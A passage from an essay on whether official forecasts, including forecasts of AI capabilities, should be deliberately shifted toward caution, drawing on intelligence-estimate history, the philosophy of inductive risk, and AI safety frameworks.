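The agencies then began to underestimate Soviet forces. In October 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. It had about 1,300. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, compared the forecasts of Soviet forces that American defence secretaries had given Congress during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The top of the forecast range was too high in only nine of 51 comparisons.

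Some analysts may have been overcorrecting for the missile gap, but the Soviet Union may also have changed its plans. Nikita Khrushchev lost power in the same month that the agencies issued their 1964 estimate, and his successors spent heavily on missiles. Even an analyst who knew exactly what Khrushchev intended would have made a forecast that was too low.

By the mid-1970s, critics were accusing the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) of complacency. In 1976 its director let a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, write a competing assessment from the same secret material. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that every major estimate the agency made from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. Since these overestimates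 began two years before Team B reported, Team B can't have been their only cause.

### Why not always assume the worst?

After an unpleasant surprise, people often suggest that analysts should assume the worst. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that this remedy would create new problems. A country can't afford to prepare for everything an enemy might do. If it tries, the enemy may see the preparations as a threat and arm itself in response, which helps make the pessimistic forecast come true. Constant alarms also dull people's reactions, as may have happened in Israel in 1973. Betts concluded that reform can reduce intelligence failures but not end them, because making a warning system more sensitive to real attacks also produces more false alarms.

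The missile gap partly supports Betts's point about provocation. The United States expanded its missile programme in the early 1960s and soon had far more missiles than the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders then built enough to catch up, but they had other reasons, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so we can't tell how much of the Soviet build-up was caused by the American one.

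### Iraq's weapons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb but not how much it had done to get one. After the war, international inspectors found a large secret programme. The agencies had failed to notice that Iraq was enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had largely given up after the Second World War.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. Their National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including probably between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. It added that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the nuclear judgement. The United States and its allies invaded the following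 March. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country afterwards and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no such stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

The earlier mistake seems to have contributed to the later one. The Butler Review, the British government's inquiry into its own intelligence on Iraq, reported in 2004 that analysts had tended to overreact to previous errors. Worst-case estimates then lost their caveats as they passed from one document to the next, and came to look like the accepted view. The evidence of overcorrection is stronger here than for the Soviet estimates, because the inquiry could read the drafts and question the people who wrote them. Iraq's years of deceiving inspectors and lies from some of the agencies' informants also contributed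 to the later mistake.

Analysts who remembered 1991 could reasonably have thought that overestimating Iraq's weapons was the less harmful error. The harm depended on what governments did with the estimate. If they had used it only to justify sending inspectors back, as happened in November 2002, the mistake would have done little harm. But they also used it to justify a war that killed more than 100,000 people. Analysts who lean towards caution can't be sure which precaution their estimate will support.

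### Punishing the last mistake

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers describe the pattern in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) as a game of ping-pong. Critics blamed intelligence agencies for failing to connect scattered clues before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for connecting unrelated clues when they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that wants to avoid blame will try not to repeat its last mistake, which makes the opposite mistake more likely.

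Tetlock and Mellers want critics to distinguish an agency that has become more alarmist from one that has become better at its job. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspicious reports concern real threats. An agency catches 60 of them and raises 90 false alarms. After a scandal over a missed threat, it lowers its standard of evidence, catches 80 and raises 270 false alarms. A committee that looks only at missed threats will conclude that the agency has improved. But its analysts are no better at telling real threats from harmless ones, and after the next embarrassing false alarm the agency will probably raise the standard again. To improve, it would have to catch 80 threats without raising more than 90 false alarms.

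Finding out whether an institution's forecasts lean one way requires checking many of them against outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies record their analysts' probabilities, compare them with what happens, and run experiments to find out which methods work. An inquiry into one disaster can't reveal a lean, because it starts from a single case already known to have gone wrong.

### How accurate are ordinary intelligence forecasts?

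In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports, mostly about the Middle East and Africa. The analysts who wrote the reports had given each forecast a numerical probability, so Mandel and Barnes could compare the probabilities with what happened.

The forecasts were very good. The analysts distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, such as giving an 80% chance to events that happen 90% of the time. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers.

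Underconfident forecasts give unlikely dangers too high a probability and likely ones too low a probability, so they don't lean towards alarm. Underconfidence does fit Tetlock and Mellers's account, because analysts who expect punishment for being confidently wrong have a reason to hedge, especially on questions that ministers care about. An equally plausible explanation is that nobody had told the analysts how accurate they were.

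The results may overstate how well intelligence agencies forecast in general. The Canadian analysts worked in a unit that already required numerical forecasts, which most agencies avoided, and many of their questions were fairly easy. They mostly predicted political events that would soon become public, whereas the analysts who were wrong about Iraq were trying to determine what was inside closed buildings. It may take years or a war to find out whether that kind of judgement was right.

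The Canadian analysts' errors were regular, so Mandel and Barnes could correct many of them simply by moving each probability further from 50%. This substantially reduced the underconfidence, and it was possible only because the analysts had written down their forecasts.

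## Should official estimates be deliberately biased?

The Environmental Protection Agency overstated cancer risks because it thought missing a dangerous chemical was worse than restricting a harmless one. An office that forecasts AI progress could reason the same way and publish an earlier date than the one it believes. In the 36-month example, where each month late is four times as bad as each month early, it would announce that the capability will arrive in 22 months.

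### The argument for an early date

The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. A single published number is never neutral, because it is the best forecast under some loss functions and a poor one under others.
2. The public loses more when officials are ready too late than when they are ready too early.
3. An official body may act on the public's behalf.
4. Readers will not adjust the number themselves.

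If all four are true, the office should make the adjustment for its readers.

The first premise is correct, as the contest in Gneiting's simulation showed, but it supports labelling the estimate rather than shifting it. An office can name the quantity it reports, as in "There is an even chance that the capability will arrive within 36 months." That sentence describes what the office believes, regardless of how an error would affect anyone. If the office wrote only "The capability will arrive in 22 months", readers couldn't tell which quantity it was reporting.

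The second premise is true of some precautions, such as hiring testers, but may be false of others, such as licensing, so no single shift in the date can suit both.

Whether a forecasting office may act on the public's behalf depends on what legislators have asked it to do. They could tell it to weigh the public's losses, much as they tell a central bank to weigh inflation against unemployment. But the *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and moving a date forward to make governments prepare sooner would be a policy recommendation.

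The fourth premise is the weakest. Players in Bolton and Katok's experiments made better choices when they saw a probability than when they saw only a recommendation, so at least some readers can allow for their own potential losses if they have the information. Others adjust by guesswork. If ministers add a year to every official date, an office may be tempted to subtract a year before publishing, and the ministers will add two years once they notice.

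### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s. They call it inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that level of certainty was high enough.

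If Rudner is right, a forecaster who announces that a capability "will arrive by 2030" has already made a moral judgment about how bad an error would be. Choosing the date with the public's losses in mind seems to go only a little further.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose the evidence makes it 99.9% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but too little for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. Whether a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. The scientist should therefore report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide,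 or make a separate decision for each.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, but conceded that Rudner's objection is one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving the probability that they are true.

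Jeffrey also criticised the minimax rule, under which people choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Anyone who follows it behaves as though nature were trying to hurt them. An office that fears being late would then have to assume that AI will improve very fast, while one that fears wasting money would have to assume that it will stall. Jeffrey allowed that extreme caution is sometimes sensible, but there was no good account of when.

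### Judgments made before the forecast

Jeffrey's answer applies to the last step, when a scientist announces a result. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that scientists also take inductive risks earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, researchers have to choose how large a difference in cancer rates counts as statistically significant. A strict standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both. Regulators who see the final result may never learn about this choice. Douglas argued that because people treat scientists as authorities, scientists are responsible for the foreseeable harm their mistakes cause.

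AI testers face a similar choice when they decide how long to keep looking for a better method, which depends partly on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

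Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If an office knows that its tests usually miss some abilities, it should raise its estimate of what models can do. This would correct a bias, and it would be right even if underestimating and overestimating did equal harm.

Douglas's argument gives less support to deliberate bias than it seems. She agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk", that a value judgment can't be evidence for a hypothesis. The harm a capability would do is a reason to search harder for it, but it doesn't make the capability more likely to exist or arrive soon.

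### Can careful wording remove the problem?

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid most of these judgments by making weaker claims. They can report the results of several models if they can't agree on one, and report only which outcomes they can rule out if they can't justify a probability. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers that nobody can reliably predict the effects of their options, lists the consequences that remain possible for each, and lets them decide how much risk to take. He thinks scientists should keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic. Betz also argues that in a democracy, elected institutions should choose society's goals, and that experts who build their own values into their findings take away some of that choice.

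The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors different instructions for six levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, they say that scientists understand a process poorly, and at the highest, they give a full probability distribution. An AI forecasting office could adopt a similar scale. It might publish a distribution for next year's benchmark scores, a rough range for when agents will do a week of software work, and no number for the chance that people lose control of AI.

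Douglas answered this in a 2009 book, which Betz quotes, arguing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgment. Betz replies that some claims are so cautious that no sensible person would worry about the remaining doubt. A response to his paper, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims, so the original criticism applies to it.

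Weak claims can also do harm, which Betz says little about. "Agents may be able to do a week of software work within two years" is almost certainly true, but it gives a finance minister very little reason to fund anything. An office that makes only such claims whenever it is unsure will seldom be wrong, but it may leave everyone unprepared. When deciding how much to hedge, it therefore has to weigh the harm of being wrong against the harm of leaving people unprepared.

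Some value judgments will probably remain in any forecast, but they can be fairly small and readers can be allowed to check them. In the 36-month example, the choice of standard deviation moves the 20th percentile from 22 months to 17, and a forecaster who can't decide between them can publish both dates. By contrast, moving the headline estimate from 36 months to 22 without explanation changes it by more than a year, and readers can't check the judgment behind the change.

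Rudner's argument seems the most favourable to deliberate bias, but he would not have wanted the office to hide any bias it introduced. He thought scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgments they make, and that those who make them unconsciously leave part of their method uncontrolled.

### Agencies with different costs

Every government has agencies that differ in the same way as Jeffrey's doctor and vet. Suppose the capability is an AI agent that can do a week of routine software work. A security agency for which being late is four times as bad as being early should be ready by month 22. An education ministry has to decide when to stop paying for basic programming courses. Stopping too early would leave employers without programmers they still need, while stopping too late would waste some money. If being early is four times as bad as being late for the ministry,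 it should plan for month 60.

If the forecasting office publishes only "22 months" and the education ministry believes it, the ministry's plan will have an expected loss of 91 units, compared with 44 if it planned for month 60 and 59 if it planned for the median. The office would have helped the security agency by roughly doubling the education ministry's expected loss. It could privately give the agency and the ministry different numbers, but they would eventually compare them.

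If the ministry knew about the bias, it could try to undo it. If it doesn't know and treats 22 months as the median, allowing for its own costs will bring it back to month 36, which is better than month 22 but still two years too early.

### How caution compounds

Forecasts often pass through several offices before anyone acts on them. Suppose a national AI institute publishes an estimate of 22 months without saying that this is its 20th percentile. An interior ministry mistakes it for the median, adjusts it for costs the institute had already allowed for, and gets 13 months. A regional health authority does the same with the ministry's figure and gets 8.

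The capability has about a 0.6% chance of arriving within 8 months. The health authority is therefore acting as if being late were about 170 times as bad as being early, even though all three offices think it is four times as bad.

The waste is smaller than this ratio suggests. If being late is four times as bad for the health authority as being early, planning for month 8, after three rounds of caution, has an expected loss of 35 units. That is worse than the 27 for month 22 but slightly better than the 38 for the median, which includes no caution. If being late and being early are equally bad, planning for month 8 still has an expected loss of 35 units, while planning for the median has 19. Eight months may also be too short to prepare, so the authority might sign emergency contracts at high prices or decide that preparation is hopeless.

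Each office in this example acted reasonably given what it knew. The first office could have prevented the whole error by adding "one chance in five" to its estimate.

### A bias that nobody can check

Suppose an office has published dates for 20 unrelated capabilities, and 16 of those dates passed before the capability arrived. If the dates were 20th percentiles, this is exactly the expected record. If they were medians, a good forecaster would do that badly or worse only about once in 170 times. Unless the office said beforehand which they were, its critics and defenders cannot settle whether the record is terrible or perfect. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts have been the subject of a long argument of this kind.

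Secret bias is also easy to abuse. Once an office accepts that it may move a date to limit the public's losses, ministers can ask it to choose an earlier date to justify a larger security budget, or a later one to postpone a law, and claim in either case to be protecting the public. The office can't say that the evidence rules out the change, because the evidence didn't determine the published date.

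If the bias becomes public, the office may lose more trust than it would from an ordinary mistake, because people would have good reason to think the forecasters had lied to them.

An official date could affect when the predicted event happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore said that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to that pace. If AI companies treated an official date the same way, publishing an early one might make them hurry. The risk is probably minor, because the leading companies have their own forecasts.

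American intelligence agencies already have a rule against this kind of bias, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must make the most accurate judgments they can and must not let a preference for a particular policy influence them. They must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. The directive also requires that the message a reader receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". An analyst who writes "22 months" but believes the figure is 36 breaks this last rule, whatever the motive.

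The directive allows for caution. It requires analysts to consider alternatives to their main judgment, especially when an unlikely event would have a large impact, and to say what new evidence would change their minds. They can therefore describe fast AI progress in detail without pretending it is the most likely outcome.

The ODNI directive's fixed phrases for probabilities would suit AI forecasts less well. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, a wider range than on the British scale. A 20% chance falls on the American boundary between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so an office that warns about 20th percentiles should print the number.

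The directive binds intelligence agencies, and an AI institute would have to adopt similar rules voluntarily. Analysts can also follow all of the rules and still be wrong. But the rules give an analyst grounds to refuse when a minister asks for a more convenient date, and ODNI has an ombudsman who hears analysts' complaints about political pressure.

### Keeping the caution out of the forecast

An office can be cautious without biasing its estimate. The simplest method is to publish the probability distribution, or at least several named quantiles. The security agency can then use the 20th percentile and the education ministry the 80th, and anyone can later score both against the outcome.

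The office can also issue warnings separately, at a stated threshold. Suppose it promises to warn any agency when there is more than a 10% chance that the capability will arrive before the agency is ready. In the 36-month example, the chance of arrival within 18 months is about 12%, so an agency that needs 18 months to set up an inspection system gets a warning today. An agency that needs six months to build a test doesn't, because the chance of arrival within six months is well under 1%. The office should base the threshold on the cost-loss ratio, and may have to raise it if agencies stop responding after false alarms.

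If ministers want a recommendation, the office can state the loss function it used. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) suggests that advisers treat social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out different policy packages for different goals. An office could write, "If being late is four times as bad as being early, be ready by month 22; if both are equally bad, by month 36." People with opposite values could accept that sentence. According to Betz, Douglas also favours making advice conditional on stated values, so two philosophers who disagree about whether science can be free of values recommend similar approaches here.

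Officials can keep the estimate unbiased and put a safety margin in the rule that uses it. Engineers do this when they estimate the heaviest load a bridge will carry and then follow a building code that requires the bridge to hold more. Everyone can see the margin and argue about its size.

AI companies have tried something similar. Barnett and Thiergart explain that early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks included a "safety buffer". The companies would test for less dangerous abilities expected to appear before the dangerous ones, and use the time in between to prepare. This fails if the gap is smaller than expected, or if a single change, such as a better training method, produces both kinds of ability at once.

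A safety margin measured in capability also gives an uncertain amount of time. Suppose a rule requires a company to strengthen security once AI agents can do tasks half as long as the dangerous length. The company would have seven months to comply if task length doubles every seven months, but only four if it doubles every four. If the security measures take six months, the rule would work in the first case and fail in the second. It would be safer to set the margin in months, using the fastest plausible growth rate, although the work would then start earlier than necessary if growth were slow.

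### Anthropic's threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic acted on a forecast without exaggerating what its current models could do. Its safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that this conclusion was not based on what it had observed from current models.

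A day earlier, in the technical report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the one in the report is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

This is better than justifying precautions by declaring that Mythos 5.2 had doubled the pace of research. A reader can accept Anthropic's view of the model and still question the company's forecast.

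But an expectation is harder to check than an observation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors could see very fast progress as a danger or a reason to buy, so outsiders had good reason to want the evidence. The declaration may also have come almost four months late, given METR's doubts about the mid-July models.

Anthropic also controls the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report. An update can be justified, for example if the old wording proved vague. But if the same organisation makes the estimate and writes the rule, it can avoid an unwelcome conclusion by changing either one. A government could reduce this problem by having one body publish the forecast and another set the margin.

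### Triggers for a review

Governments could also agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their plans. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption that transformative AI is far away if AI systems can complete several-week software projects by themselves, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Yet Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should treat such events as triggers for a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are difficult to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They think the main benefit of tracking such indicators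 is that officials assess them regularly and learn to discuss them in the same terms.

These doubts are reasonable, but a trigger with no consequences is easy to ignore. A government could make the review automatic and leave the response open. For example, when an agent completes a software project of several weeks, the responsible minister might have 30 days to publish a decision and the reasons for it. The minister could decide to do nothing, but would have to say so in public. An automatic response may also be sensible for a few measures that would do little harm if the trigger turned out to be a mistake, such as giving testers early access to the next model.

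### A model estimate

An official estimate that follows these principles can be short. The one below uses the probabilities from the 36-month example and an invented office.

> This estimate, issued on 1 January 2027 and due for update on 1 April 2027, covers when an AI agent will be able to do a forty-hour week of routine software work without human help, succeeding in at least 80% of attempts on the office's unpublished tests. It covers what the best system can do, not when employers will use it. The office sees a 20% chance that such an agent will exist by November 2028, a 50% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2032. It has not moved these dates to allow for the consequences of being wrong. The office may be overconfident. If its uncertainty should be 50% larger, the 20% date is June 2028 and the 80% date is June 2033. The office warns agencies when the chance that the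 agent will arrive before they finish preparing is above 10%, so agencies that need 18 months or more should begin now. The planning date is November 2028 if being late is four times as bad as being early, January 2030 if both are equally bad, and January 2032 if being early is four times as bad. Each minister decides which case applies. The office will publish a new estimate within 30 days if an agent reaches the same success rate on 20-hour tasks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

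This fits on one page, and an office could score it later. The updates are quarterly because Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

A real office should fix some weaknesses in this example estimate. It gives only about a 2% chance that the capability takes more than ten years, which is probably too low given how often people have expected too much of AI. Ministers also can't see from the forecast how their own decisions would change the dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for this purpose, such as how the dates would move if governments invested more or less in AI.

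### A minister who wants one number

Gneiting thinks forecasts should be probabilities, but accepts that people often need a single number for decisions, reporting requirements or ease of communication. Steele (2012) argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make value judgments for deep-seated practical reasons. A minister who won't read a page and will hear only one number is a good example, because the adviser has to leave out almost everything, which requires deciding whether an overestimate or an underestimate would be worse.

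The adviser should first find out what the number is for. If the minister has to decide when the testing staff must be ready, and accepts that being late is four times as bad as being early, the adviser should say, "Be ready by November 2028." Giving only this date is honest because it is advice about when to be ready, not a claim that the capability will arrive then. If the minister only wants to know when the capability will arrive, the adviser should say, "There's an even chance by January 2030."

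Choosing an estimate is harder if the minister won't say what it is for, or intends to use it for everything. The adviser then has to guess how harmful an error in each direction would be, and no single number will suit every use. The median is probably best in this case. It is a poor guide for the security agency, but the other agencies can adjust it for the errors that would harm them most, and the next office to receive it is less likely to add caution to a date that already includes some.

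The minister may still say on television that the government's experts expect the capability in November 2028. No choice of number prevents this. But the adviser can write down the forecast, the planning date and the assumed costs before the meeting. The office can then publish a correction the same day, and the minister's successor will know that the experts thought the capability was as likely to arrive before January 2030 as after it.
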